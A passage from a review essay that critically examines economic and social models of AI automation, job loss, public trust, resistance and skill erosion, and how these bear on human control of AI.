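The automation module treats capability and use separately. The size of the largest training run mainly determines which tasks AI can do. The share of these tasks rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, so if the user sets the distance from first to full automation at six orders of magnitude, every tenfold increase automates another sixth of the tasks that people had at the start. The computing power available to run the trained systems determines how many "digital workers" do each task. The module includes no lag for firms to reorganise, because the planner deploys AI wherever that is worthwhile.

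What slows the economy down is the cost of building quickly. To add an amount I to the capital stock K in a year, the planner has to spend

I + aI²/(2K)

where a is an adjustment-cost parameter measured in years. If K is 100 and a is 4, adding 5 units costs 5.5, but adding 50 costs 100. Building ten times as fast costs 18 times as much. Computing hardware also gets more expensive the faster the planner buys it, so a jump in capability cannot turn into data centres and factories overnight.

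In *GATE*, the user must assume either that workers move instantly and without cost to tasks that AI cannot do, or that they can never change tasks. The choice matters because *GATE* treats tasks as complements, so the tasks that AI cannot do limit the gains from automating the others. For example, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and unlimited digital workers on every automated task, automating 90% of tasks raises the economy's combined labour input to 100 times its original level if people can move freely to the remaining 10%, but only to ten times if they cannot.

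Neither setting produces a realistic unemployment rate. *GATE* has no job search, retraining, wages or new kinds of task. It acknowledges that allowing free movement may understate short-term unemployment and that allowing none may overstate the disruption. It also assigns all consumption to one representative household, so it leaves out the fall in a worker's spending after losing a job, which matters for the rest of the chain.

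### An AI that learns from the workers it replaces

The Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond published Wang and Wong's model as a working paper in 2026. It starts from the unemployment equation and adds AI as a second cause of job loss. With H for the share of people in work and A for AI capability, a simplified form is

dH/dt = f(1 − H) − (s + xA)H

dA/dt = (μH − δ)A

In the first equation, more capable AI displaces people faster, at a rate set by their exposure x. In the second, AI learns at rate μ from the people who use it at work and deteriorates at rate δ as errors build up. When a firm gets the chance to replace a worker, it first tries to renegotiate the wage. It dismisses the worker only if AI is worth more to the firm than what the firm and worker can jointly gain by continuing.

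In the main run, employment starts at 95%, falls by 11.5 percentage points in five years and ends at 73.2%. Output per worker ends 366% higher.

Employment settles at about 73% because AI capability stops changing only when μH equals δ, which fixes the employed share, H, at δ/μ = 0.462/0.632. How fast people find jobs and how exposed they are to AI don't affect this figure. If employment were higher, AI would keep learning and displacing workers, and if it were lower, AI would deteriorate and employment would recover.

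The result is only as reliable as those two numbers, and neither measures what the model needs. For μ, Wang and Wong take a typical "learning rate" from machine learning, 0.001, and apply it to each hour that people work with AI. In machine learning, the learning rate is a setting engineers choose to control the size of the adjustment a training program makes at each step. It does not measure how much an AI system improves from an hour of office use. They give its usual range as 0.0001 to 0.01. At the top of that range, the formula leaves 7% of people in work. At the bottom, AI loses capability faster than it gains it, and nobody loses a job to it. For δ, they use the 18-month doubling time of Moore's law as the time in which AI loses half its capability, though Moore's law describes chips getting better. Their alternative is an error rate of 4% a month, from a range of 2% to 15%. An error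 rate of 2% would lower final employment to 38%.

The path of unemployment is also a problem, because most of the five-year job loss happens almost as soon as the run begins. At the start, AI adds 0.44 to a yearly job-loss rate of 0.21, roughly tripling it. Under the model's equations, unemployment then rises from 5% to about 13% in the first six months.

Wang and Wong support the model with several comparisons to outside figures, but two are flawed. They compare the model's output growth of 7.08% per year with a Goldman Sachs forecast of 7% over ten years. Over ten years, the model's output per worker rises by 103%, about 15 times the forecast. They also compare the 11.5-point loss of employment with layoffs of 5% to 15% at companies such as Meta and Intel. These companies were in the news for cutting staff, so their layoffs are weak evidence about a whole country.

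The model's more durable contribution is a second possible outcome. If firms have much more bargaining power, they can use the threat of replacement to hold wages down and keep their workers. AI then keeps learning from a nearly fully employed workforce and improves without limit. For some parameter values both outcomes are possible, and firms' expectations determine which one occurs. No one could tell from present data which outcome an economy was heading for. With the standard parameters, only the outcome with heavy job loss exists.

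### When lost wages cut spending

People who lose their wages spend less, which can cause other people to lose their jobs. Suppose every 100 lost jobs reduce spending enough to remove another 40, those 40 remove 16 more, and so on. The total comes to about 167. Job losses would grow without limit only if every 100 lost jobs removed at least 100 more. Unemployment benefits, lower prices, and spending or investment by the owners of AI all weaken this effect.

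*In the Shadow of Smith's Invisible Hand* (Occhipinti, Hynes and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to simulate how AI adoption could affect employment and consumption, using an Australian system dynamics model. It represents AI adoption as growth in capital per hour of work, which has averaged 1.8% a year in Australia. In the model, if this growth rises to 7% a year, the number of people without enough work is twice the baseline by 2050, disposable income per person is 26% lower and consumption is 21% lower. At 11%, Australia would need to create jobs at 10.8 times the present rate to keep consumption from falling below the baseline over 20 years.

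In Occhipinti and colleagues' model, capital per hour grows at a rate fixed in advance, job loss depends on capital, and consumption depends on income and prices, but consumption never affects jobs. The equations therefore do not contain the "self-reinforcing cycle of recessionary pressures" that they describe the economy as possibly entering beyond a threshold. The threshold is the point at which consumption falls below the baseline, not a tipping point.

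The modellers also drew the most important relationships by hand, as curves. In one curve, doubling capital per hour roughly triples the rate at which people end up without enough work, and they give no source for this. In another, prices fall by at most 20%, on half of what people buy, so cheaper goods can make up for an income loss of at most about 10%, however productive AI becomes. The uncertainty intervals come from 200 runs that vary four other inputs but not these curves.

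The 10.8-fold figure is large mainly because the model's present rate of job creation is so low. At that rate, only about 31,000 Australians a year move into sufficient work, out of a labour force of 14.6 million. Multiplying that by 10.8 gives about 330,000 a year, or 2.3% of the labour force, which would still be a lot to sustain for 20 years.

Moosavihaghighi's US model, presented to the System Dynamics Society in 2025 in *System Dynamics Analysis of AI's Socioeconomic Impact*, treats lost spending as a balancing feedback. Unemployment reduces demand, so firms earn less and cut their investment in AI, which slows automation. Occhipinti and colleagues instead expect lost spending to reinforce the decline. Both could happen in a real recession, since firms with falling sales can cut machines, staff or both. The outcome depends on which they cut first, and neither study has evidence on that.

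Moosavihaghighi's model projects similar unemployment rates for 2035 in all four scenarios: 5.2% if present trends continue, 6.5% if US firms race to outspend the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, 4.8% if they adopt its cheaper models instead, and 4.3% under a broad package of taxes, retraining and hiring quotas. The model reproduces unemployment from 2000 to 2024 with an average error of 2.8%. But AI can have had little effect on unemployment in those years, so the good fit is almost no evidence that the model captures AI's effect correctly.

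The figures also contradict one another. Under the broad package, the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, falls to 0.37 in one part of the paper and to 0.42 in another. The AI tax in a different scenario is 3% in the list of parameters and 1.5% in the conclusions. The paper mentions sensitivity tests but does not report their results. Unemployment stays low partly because AI investment grows by only 3.5% a year, from $104 billion in 2024 to $152 billion in 2035, after growing by about 15% a year since 2000. The results are given to more decimal places than any knowledge of 2035 can justify. Both studies are less useful as forecasts than as lists of the links that a better model would have to measure.

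### Who receives the income

Unemployment does not show who gains from automation. To show that, a model needs a production function, the rule that turns inputs such as labour and capital into output. *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI* (Stiefenhofer, 2025) runs the same transition through ten production functions. It tracks a "power shift" index, which is the share of all income that goes to artificial general intelligence (AGI), counting what AGI earns both as labour and as capital.

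A smaller version of the comparison shows why the function matters so much. Let an economy have one unit of human labour L and one of AI labour M, each receiving half the income, with output

Q = (½L^ρ + ½M^ρ)^(1/ρ)

AI can easily replace people when ρ is close to 1, but production requires both when ρ is negative. The table assumes that AI labour grows a hundredfold while human labour stays the same. The rows for Cobb-Douglas, the standard textbook function, and for fixed proportions are limiting cases of the same formula.

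| Production function | Output (from 1) | AI's share of income | Human income compared with the start | Output lost if people stop working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy substitution (ρ = 0.9) | 47 | 98% | 1.5 times | 2% |
| Cobb-Douglas | 10 | 50% | 10 times | All |
| Complements (ρ = −1) | 2.0 | 1% | 3.9 times | All |
| Fixed proportions | 1 | 0% | 2 times | All |

The same growth in AI gives it nearly all the income or none of it, depending on how easy substitution is. Stiefenhofer uses the same ρ of 0.9 and likewise finds in simulations that AI takes over quickly where substitution is easy and slowly where production needs fixed proportions.

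The Cobb-Douglas simulation should be read with more caution. In that function, an input's share of income depends only on the exponents, so even a millionfold increase in AI labour would leave AI's share unchanged. Stiefenhofer raises AI's exponents during the run, from 0.3 to 0.85 for labour and from 0.35 to 0.75 for capital. By the formula, this increases AI's share from 41% to 63%. The shift in power is therefore an assumption of the simulation, as is the S-shaped path that the paper presents as a finding. The exponents also add up to far more than 1, so if every input earned what it adds to production, total payments would be at least 1.6 times the value of the output.

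Human income rises in every row of the table, even where people's share shrinks to 2%. More AI labour makes human labour relatively scarce, which raises its value. For wages to fall in a model, AI has to move into work that only people could do before, or compete with people for something scarce, such as land or energy. *GATE* allows for both. Its tasks are complements, but within a task that AI can do, digital workers are perfect substitutes for people. Human labour therefore stays valuable while some necessary tasks still require people, and could lose its value quickly when AI takes over the last of them. Kulveit and colleagues' illustrative wage curve, which rises and then collapses, follows the same logic.

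### What the labour data of 2026 show

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US reported that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if its pre-pandemic trend had continued. Axios reported in "1m+ missing jobs" that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The gap came from reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and the report names AI as a possible cause.

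If AI is the cause, it is acting mainly on hiring, which conflicts with Wang and Wong's model, where AI acts almost entirely through dismissals. Hiring speeds up in the model because more productive workers give firms reason to advertise more jobs. An unemployed person's chance of finding work within a month rises from 28% to over 37%.

The early part of the model's path does not fit the data either. The model starts from hiring data for 2023 and loses about eight percentage points of employment within six months, which in the US would be roughly 14 million jobs. Actual employment grew by 3.7 million over three and a half years, according to the sum of the report's two figures. The long-run result might still hold with a slower start, but the model would then need an adoption lag, which it lacks.

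Other sectors added far more jobs than white-collar work lost, which is consistent with *GATE*'s assumption that people move freely, but the totals do not show who took the new jobs. A graduate who fails to find an office job may work in a warehouse, stay at university or give up looking, and the unemployment rate counts only people who are out of work and still looking. Fewer white-collar openings could therefore seriously harm young people's careers with little effect on that rate.

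Whether AI is responsible is less certain. A gap measured from a pre-pandemic trend includes the effects of everything else that has changed since, such as higher interest rates and the end of the hiring boom that followed the lockdowns. Comparing occupations gives better evidence. Wang and Wong cite a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, which found a 13% relative decline in employment among early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, after allowing for shocks that hit whole firms. This fits the pattern of missing hires, since early-career workers depend most on new openings.

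None of this tests the demand loop. Total employment is still growing, so lost wages have not yet cut spending on the scale these models describe.

### When lost work means lost influence

Job loss weakens people's influence when that influence came from their work. The last column of the table, which shows the effect of a general strike, is one way to measure this. Where AI easily replaces people, a strike would reduce output by 2%, and employers could ignore it. In the other three rows, it would stop production. The number of people employed doesn't reliably indicate how much leverage they have. A small workforce that does the last tasks AI cannot do might have more bargaining power than a large one that AI could replace immediately. However, most people would be outside that small workforce and would gain little from its leverage unless its members bargained on their behalf.

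Workers can also lose bargaining power without losing their jobs. In Wang and Wong's model, the threat of replacement lowers the wages of workers who keep their jobs. In the outcome with unlimited AI growth, unemployment is no higher than before AI, but workers can receive a smaller share of output than in the outcome where a quarter of them are unemployed.

Taxes are the other main link. Suppose an economy has an output of 100, with 60 going to wages and 40 to owners, and the government taxes wages at 30% and owners' income at 10%. It collects 22, of which wage earners pay 82%. AI then triples output while total wages stay at 60. Revenue rises to 42 but falls to 14% of output, and wage earners now pay 43% of it. The government can bring revenue back to 22% of output by taxing owners' income at 20%. It would then depend on owners for nearly three-quarters of its revenue, and a government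 that depends on a few large taxpayers has reason to listen to them. Moosavihaghighi's model includes a loop of this kind, in which wealth brings political influence, which leads to tax cuts and lighter regulation that add to wealth.

Job loss need not have these effects if people have a secure claim on what AI produces. The power-shift index does not capture this possibility because it treats all AI income as belonging to AI, although under present law it belongs to whoever owns the systems. An AI share of 98% would mean extreme concentration if a few families owned the systems, but near equality if every citizen held equal shares. Stiefenhofer simulates a 25% tax on AI profits, a 15% dividend for everyone and 20% cooperative ownership of AI capital, and finds cooperative ownership the most effective. The ranking depends on rates chosen in advance, so it is weak evidence for one policy over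 another.

Transfers and ownership differ in how much power they give people. A monthly payment keeps people fed and spending, which weakens the demand loop. But recipients have nothing to withhold if the government cuts the payment, so their position depends on elections and courts continuing to work. Shares with voting rights give people some say over the companies for as long as they keep the shares. If they could sell them, many of those without wages would probably have to, and ownership could become concentrated again within a generation.

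Job loss has a less direct effect on people's ability to correct or switch off AI systems. It angers the public, which pushes governments to act, and it causes people to lose skills they need to check AI's work.

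## Public trust and political response

Job loss and scandals change AI policy only if people act on them, by refusing to use AI, voting differently or ignoring the authorities. Modellers usually represent this response with a stock called trust, which falls after bad news and recovers in quieter times. But people can trust or distrust AI systems, the firms that make them and the institutions that govern them, and these kinds of trust don't all affect human control in the same way.

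### Trust in systems, firms and institutions

Trust in an AI system is the willingness to rely on what it produces. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports a June survey of 3,488 US adults by the Pew Research Center. In the survey, 60% were uncomfortable with AI for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, and 30% were comfortable. Many accepted AI for particular jobs, especially administrative ones, as long as a person reviewed its work.

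Trust in a firm depends more on its motives than trust in its products does. Someone can find a chatbot reliable and still expect the company behind it to put profit first. *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (Ludwig, 2026) reports that in November, 33% of US adults had confidence in tech leaders to act in the public's interest. No other group that Pew asked about scored lower.

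Trust in institutions is the belief that governments, regulators and courts can keep AI in check and will try to. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a September poll of 2,140 US adults by AP-NORC, a survey centre. In the poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% the Republicans, and 39% trusted neither party to do a good job.

Distrust of AI systems and firms can protect human control. When customers hold off on using AI and legislators restrict it, deployment slows, which leaves more time to find faults. Distrust of institutions weakens control, because a regulator needs a budget and needs people to accept its decisions.

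A loss of public trust can slow both AI development and the growth of oversight. Suppose capability grows by 40% a year and oversight capacity by 30%, so the control margin (the ratio of oversight capacity to capability) shrinks by 7% a year. If a backlash against AI firms slows capability growth to 25%, the margin grows by 4% a year. But if the public also turns against regulators and growth in oversight capacity drops to 10%, the margin shrinks by 12% a year, faster than before the backlash, even though AI is advancing more slowly.

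In *Stability of AI Governance Systems*, Lai, Liang and Huang define trust as confidence in AI systems that make public decisions. This definition combines trust in the system with trust in the institution that uses it, and a model with a single trust variable can't represent cases where the two differ.

### How controversy feeds on itself

In that model, every simulated person has a trust level between 0 and 2. At each step, this level moves toward the trust levels of the people who influence them, is pulled back toward its initial value, and drops in response to controversy. Controversy reflects what people perceive, whether or not the AI system did any harm. It combines a constant baseline with a memory of the past that fades but also reinforces itself, as when coverage of one scandal prompts journalists to look for others.

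With one average person standing for the whole public, and with numbers chosen for illustration, the equations are

T(next) = 0.6T + 0.4T₀ − 0.3S

H(next) = gH + 0.2T + bS

S = m + H

T is trust, T₀ is the initial view, S is controversy, m is the baseline of controversy, and H is the memory. g is the share of the memory that remains after each step, and b measures how strongly controversy produces more controversy.

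The +0.2 is surprising because it means higher trust leads to more controversy. Lai and colleagues reason that people who expect near-perfect performance pay more attention when a system fails, and they call the positive sign a modelling choice. The positive sign creates a balancing feedback in which controversy lowers trust, and lower trust then reduces controversy.

To find out whether trust recovers from a scandal, compare two runs that are identical except that the scandal happens in only one of them. The gap between them follows a simple rule in which T₀ and m cancel out:

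| | Trust gap now | Controversy gap now |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to next trust gap | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| Contribution to next controversy gap | 0.2 | g + b |

The long-run behaviour of the gap depends on the eigenvalues of this matrix, which are the solutions λ of

λ² − (0.6 + g + b)λ + 0.6(g + b) + 0.06 = 0

The gap dies out if the largest eigenvalue is below 1 in magnitude and keeps growing if it is above 1. With g = 0.7 and b = 0.2, the magnitude is about 0.77 and trust recovers. With the same g and b = 0.5, it is about 1.07, and the gap eventually grows by 7% a step. The next table shows the effect of a scandal that raises controversy by 0.5 at step 0.

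| Step | Trust gap, b = 0.2 | Controversy gap, b = 0.2 | Trust gap, b = 0.5 | Controversy gap, b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.15 | 0.45 | −0.15 | 0.60 |
| 3 | −0.25 | 0.29 | −0.37 | 0.77 |
| 5 | −0.21 | 0.15 | −0.53 | 0.94 |
| 10 | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.86 | 1.38 |

After one step, trust has fallen by the same amount in both cases, so observers could not tell from the first poll after a scandal which kind of society this is.

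The boundary between recovery and growth lies at g + b = 1.15. Without any link to trust, controversy would sustain itself at g + b = 1. The boundary is 0.15 higher because Lai and colleagues chose a sign that makes lower trust calm controversy. If distrust increased controversy instead, with −0.2 in place of +0.2, the boundary would drop to 0.85, and the society with b = 0.2 would not recover either, because its largest eigenvalue would be 1.04.

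In the paper's runs this hardly matters, because the links between trust and controversy are very weak. The coefficient that is 0.2 here is 0.005 in the baseline run and 0.05 in most of the others, and controversy lowers trust by a factor of 0.01 to 0.05 instead of 0.3. The boundary then lies almost exactly at g + b = 1, so the criterion mostly tests whether controversy can keep itself going.

The weak links also explain why echo chambers affect who trusts AI but not whether trust recovers under the settings Lai and colleagues use. They compare ten people who influence one another at random with ten split into two echo chambers. The average difference in trust between the two groups is about 0.01 in the random network and 0.11 with echo chambers, but the stability boundary is nearly the same.

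### Why high trust can be fragile

The initial view T₀ helps determine how much people trust AI but does not appear in the matrix that determines recovery, so high trust can go with slow recovery. For example, suppose links are as weak as those in the paper's baseline run and m is 0.1. In a society with T₀ = 1.8, g = 0.5 and b = 0.48, trust settles at about 1.58 out of 2, but the damage from a scandal takes about 34 steps to halve. In a second society, with T₀ = 0.5, g = 0.3 and b = 0.2, trust settles at only 0.49, but the damage halves in less than 1.5 steps. The first society is also close to the boundary and would cross it if b rose by about 0.02.

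No scandal, however large, can push a society across that boundary, because scandals change trust and controversy but not the parameters. A society crosses it only if the way it reacts changes, for example because the news system keeps old scandals in view for longer. Past the boundary, controversy can rise without a new scandal. In the example with b = 0.5, it rises at every step as long as trust stays above zero.

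In real societies, some scandals probably lower trust permanently. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that their linear equations leave out such tipping points. The equations also assume that good and bad news have equal and opposite effects on trust, although the paper describes trust as much easier to destroy than to rebuild. Nobody has calibrated the parameters to data.

Stability also doesn't mean that people are right to trust the system. Trust may return quickly because an agency repaired a biased system, or because the people the system harmed gave up complaining. A government could lower b from 0.5 to 0.2 by correcting faults before they lead to further scandals, or by censoring reports about them, and the two policies would be equally good under the equations. But they would have opposite effects on human control, because censorship removes the information that people need to correct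 the system.

### Rejecting AI without fighting it

Public distrust protects human control only if it leads people to act. Ray (2026), in *The Evolutionary Dynamics of AI, Politicization, Contestation, and Trust in Science Funding*, models a case in which it does not. A science-funding agency, whose decisions many people see as political, uses AI to replace expert reviewers who protest. The case is hypothetical because the main US funding agencies currently prohibit AI in peer review.

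Scientists can review as usual, refuse to review, flood the agency with extra proposals, or both refuse and flood. Members of the public can accept AI review, reject it or sue. At each step, people compare their payoff with someone else's and may copy that person's strategy. The probability of copying rises with the difference in payoff. The agency uses more AI as its backlog grows, up to a ceiling of 85%. Public acceptance rebuilds the legitimacy of AI review, while rejection, lawsuits and protests by scientists reduce it.

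In the main run, every scientist eventually floods the agency. The workload rises to 2.5 times its normal level, but human reviewers and AI together can handle only 1.6 times the normal level. Public acceptance of AI review rises briefly, then collapses until almost everyone rejects it. The legitimacy of the agency and of AI review both fall to zero within a few hundred steps. Lawsuits also fall to zero, which Ray interprets as disengagement, with people no longer believing in the process or contesting it.

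Of the public's three options, only lawsuits directly make the agency use less AI, so its AI use reaches the 85% ceiling despite near-universal rejection. AI use reaches the same ceiling in a "transparent rollout" run, where acceptance rebuilds legitimacy about twice as fast and the public comes to fully accept AI review. The backlog is also the same, so an agency can regain public trust and still be unable to do its job.

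In the model, whether people sue depends heavily on the cost of suing. At the lowest cost Ray tested, between 28% and 97% of the public end up suing, depending on how many others must join before a lawsuit becomes worthwhile. Above a cost of about 0.28 units, almost nobody sues. The disengagement in the main run therefore results from the assumed costs, and Ray warns that the results do not predict how courts behave. But they suggest that low-cost ways to object, such as collective lawsuits or an independent complaints body, could determine whether distrust has any effect.

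Unlike the equations of Lai and colleagues, Ray's model has tipping points. If 7% of scientists resist at the start, legitimacy recovers fully, but if 20% do, it collapses. Runs from the same starting point can also end differently by chance. In 100 such runs, each with 400 scientists and 400 members of the public, legitimacy recovered in 38 and collapsed in 62. The main result also depends on the model's structure. Ray tried four versions with additional links between legitimacy and the agency's capacity, and two of them turned the collapse into a recovery. In every version, though, legitimacy and capacity could fail separately.

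### American opinion in 2026

US polls from autumn 2026 show a lot of distrust, but most adults still want the government to act on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten wanted the government to make protecting workers and keeping AI under human control a high priority, with similar shares in both parties. This group must include many people who trust neither party on AI.

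Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an October poll in which 66% of respondents wanted more regulation, six points more than in December 2025. Respondents could choose up to three bodies they would trust to regulate AI. Independent experts came first with 48%, followed by a new federal agency with 33%. AI companies got 21%, and 17% of respondents trusted none of the listed bodies. So the public would give authority to institutions that mostly do not exist yet. A modeller who treats trust in institutions as one number would miss these differences, because people can distrust politicians and still accept the decisions of an expert body.

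Trust in AI systems can coexist with support for regulation. Among frequent users of AI, 40% are more hopeful than anxious and 26% are more anxious than hopeful. Among people who rarely or never use it, 11% are more hopeful and 58% are more anxious. Yet 62% of frequent users want more regulation, only slightly below the overall figure. Even if familiarity made people trust AI more, demand for regulation might hardly fall.

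Navigator Research also found that 49% of people who are worried about their finances or the economy are more anxious than hopeful about AI, compared with 29% of those who are economically confident. This fits models in which unemployment lowers trust, but some people may just be more prone to worry in general.

People also react to job losses they only expect. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) surveyed 1,026 Swedes in 2024 for *When Will AI Transform Society?* Of these, 41% expected AI to cause a major rise in unemployment, and 34% expected superintelligent machines beyond human control. Among the 42% of respondents who were ambivalent, about 70% expected the rise in unemployment and 81% expected major medical breakthroughs. A model in which trust falls only after people lose their jobs would start the political response too late, and a single scale from trust to distrust could not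 represent the ambivalent respondents.

It is less clear how much political pressure this creates. The share of Americans who put AI among their top five issues for the president and Congress rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August, 16% in September and 21% in October. But 61% named the cost of living, so a politician who ignores AI can still win on other issues. Views of the danger also differ by party, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling AI's risks very serious in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

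These polls can't show whether trust would recover from a scandal. To estimate g and b, researchers would have to ask the same people the same questions many times, before and after scandals with known dates. They would also have to record what people do, because someone who has given up answers a poll much like someone who is about to protest.

### Resistance, conflict and reinterpretation

Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences thinks that scenarios of gradual loss of control leave out most of the public and political response. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, published in August 2026, he examines Kulveit and colleagues' argument that people lose influence as institutions stop needing them, and a similar scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. Both contain many feedback loops, but Jedlička objects that all of the loops make the decline worse and none counteracts it.

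The most obvious omission is public resistance to AI. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička sees early signs of something similar in the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, in hunger strikes against AI development and in attempts to sabotage AI by corrupting its training data. Many of the workers whose jobs AI threatens are highly skilled, which may help them organise.

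Resistance to AI can lead to conflict between groups. People whose income depends on AI companies could organize to defend the technology, while people who have lost work or autonomy to it could organize against it. Each side would react to the other as well as to AI, so politics could change suddenly even if the technology improved smoothly.

Jedlička's third point is that how people interpret events can affect what happens next. If enough customers believe that a bank is failing, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound before. Similarly, he argues that whether AI caused a round of layoffs matters less than whether the public blames it. People who expect AI to transform everything may act on that expectation and change AI's development before any technical breakthrough. He calls such a break in society's behaviour a "social singularity".

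The charge that Kulveit and colleagues ignore resistance is only partly fair. They argue that strikes lose their power once nobody needs the strikers' labor, and Jedlička himself notes that they expect AI-equipped security forces to hold back a revolution. Both sides expect some resistance but disagree about whether it would work.

Simulations are less open to the criticism than verbal scenarios, since some already contain balancing loops. In the AI Safety Camp model, for example, incidents create public grievance, which eventually leads to laws. Reinterpretation is much harder to include because it changes the parameters, which modellers usually hold constant during a run. If the public started blaming AI for every layoff, the −0.3 in the trust equation might double. Such a change can move a society across the stability boundary, which no single scandal could do.

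Jedlička gives no equations or probabilities, and he does not specify when each mechanism would prevail. His account allows for backlash, a strengthened status quo, or disempowerment, so almost any future would be consistent with it. It is useful as a list of mechanisms missing from a simulation, but not as a rival forecast.

### Resistance that comes too late

The main reply to Jedlička is that people may resist only after they have lost the means to succeed, or that the AI industry may weaken their resistance. A small model with invented numbers can represent both possibilities. Let V be people's influence, which starts at 1, and let automation remove 0.04 of it a year. Once people start resisting,

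dV/dt = −0.04 + rV(1 − V)

The strength of resistance, r, is multiplied by 1 − V because people have little to protest about until they have lost something, and by V because they need influence to win anything back.

Without resistance, people's influence (V) reaches zero after 25 years. With resistance at r = 0.25, losses and gains balance at V = 0.8 and at V = 0.2, and the lower value is a tipping point. If people start resisting after ten years, when V is 0.6, their influence climbs back toward 0.8. If they wait 21 years, V is down to 0.16, and resistance only delays the fall to zero from year 25 to about year 30.

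Suppose companies use lobbying and campaign money to halve r. Resistance then wins back at most 0.031 a year, which is less than the 0.04 that automation removes. Influence runs out in about 66 years, even if people resist from the first day. It also runs out eventually for any other r below 0.16.

All of this depends on the factor V. If people could resist just as well without influence, the equation would be dV/dt = −0.04 + r(1 − V). With r = 0.25, influence would return to 0.84 from any starting point, so it would never be too late to resist. Kulveit and colleagues' point about strikes supports keeping the factor, but Jedlička's history suggests that people without much formal power can still riot, sabotage machines and overthrow governments. Neither source has evidence from a society in which AI does most of the work and runs the police.

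Jedlička's own examples partly support the reply. He says the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and he accepts that a suppressed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades. He also expects the technology industry to influence legislators and allows that governments may ignore warnings. In his favour, the polls show widespread concern about AI while most people still have jobs and votes, which in the small model corresponds to resisting while V is high.

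*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) makes a stronger case that resistance would fail. In its model, human institutions' ability to contest AI decisions falls below the point of no return within 15 to 20 years. Common remedies, such as formal ways to challenge decisions and guaranteed attention for high-impact problems, delay this to 25 to 35 years but do not prevent it. These figures come from a simulation that starts in a world that already has artificial general intelligence.

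Sahoo also gives a reason public outrage might do harm. Systems that select news to attract attention favour visible crises, and governments respond by moving money and staff to whichever crisis gets the most attention. Each crisis uses up emergency funds and pulls analysts away from preventing the next. Outrage would then be part of a reinforcing feedback loop, whereas Jedlička would expect a balancing one. The result probably depends on whether people demand a permanent, well-funded regulator, which would build capacity, or an immediate response to each scandal, which could drain it.

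Sahoo proposes constitutionally protected budgets for prevention and a rule that people must deliberate on the most important decisions themselves, even if AI would decide faster. The rule is meant to keep people in practice, because in Sahoo's account they lose the ability to deliberate when they don't use it.

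## Loss of human skill and of the ability to check AI work

Sahoo worries that people who stop deliberating will lose the ability to do it, and the same worry applies to any skill people need for checking AI work. For example, an accountant might give part of her bookkeeping to an AI system, become slower and less confident with less practice, and so hand over more. After some years she would still sign the accounts but no longer notice errors she would once have caught. She would have lost some control over the accounts even though the AI system had always followed her instructions.

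Her employer may not notice either. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) describes how plausible AI output leads even managers acting in good faith to conclude that AI has replaced the skill as well as the work. They hire fewer beginners, and the loss becomes visible only when something unusual breaks and few people understand the system well enough to repair it.

### Two equations for skill and delegation

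*The enrichment paradox* models this loop with two equations. H is human skill and D is the share of tasks that people delegate, both between 0 and 1. K is AI capability on the same scale as H.

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = D(1 − D)·[γ(K − H) + δD]

The skill equation has a learning term and a forgetting term. People learn only from tasks they do themselves (1 − D), faster if they already have some skill (H) and more slowly as they approach mastery (1 − H). The constant ε, set at 0.01, lets someone with no skill start learning again. Forgetting increases with delegation. In the delegation equation, people delegate more when AI is better than they are, at a rate set by γ, and when others around them delegate, at a rate set by δ.

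The paper's standard values are α = 0.05, β = 0.03 and 0.5 for both γ and δ. With these values, someone with a skill of 0.8 gains about 0.005 of skill per time step if they delegate 10% of tasks, but loses 0.008 if they delegate half.

For any K below 1, the equations have two stable outcomes. People either keep full skill and delegate nothing, or lose all skill and delegate everything. Highly skilled people outperform AI, so they have little reason to delegate and practice keeps them skilled, while unskilled people have a strong reason to delegate and so never practise. A boundary separates the starting points that lead to each outcome, and better AI moves this boundary closer to full skill. At K = 0.5, one point on the boundary has a skill of 0.78 and delegation of 28%. At K = 0.95, the corresponding point has a skill of 0.98 and delegation of 3%, so a small lapse from full skill is enough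 to start the decline.

### Where the threshold of 0.85 comes from

The equations lose the full-skill outcome only when K reaches 1. The paper's threshold of about 0.85 comes from its agent-based version. The modellers ran it 50 times at each of 50 values of K and recorded average skill at the end:

| AI capability K | Average human skill |
|---|---|
| below 0.80 | above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.59 |
| 0.90 | 0.16 |
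| 0.95 | 0.05 |

The threshold is the point where this curve is steepest. The modellers explain that random fluctuations push people across the boundary before K reaches 1. The threshold of 0.85 also depends on where people start, so it isn't a property of AI itself. The simulated people begin with a skill of about 0.8 and delegate about 10% of tasks. By a rough calculation, the equations alone lead from there to total dependence once K passes about 0.75. People who started with more skill and delegated less would stay independent at much higher values of K.

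The modellers also estimate K for real systems by dividing an AI model's benchmark scores by those of human experts. GPT-4's K was already 0.86 in March 2023, and later models score higher. If the threshold were real, the collapse should have begun by now. But the time steps in these runs don't correspond to weeks or years, so the simulation doesn't predict when the damage should become visible.

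### How much practice preserves

The paper's results do not support its introduction's claim that doing 20% of tasks without AI preserves most human skill. At K = 0.9, average skill ends at 0.159 without a practice rule and at 0.305 with 20% practice. The 20% rule leaves skill 92% higher than no rule, but still at less than two-fifths of its starting level. With 40% practice, average skill ends at 0.528.

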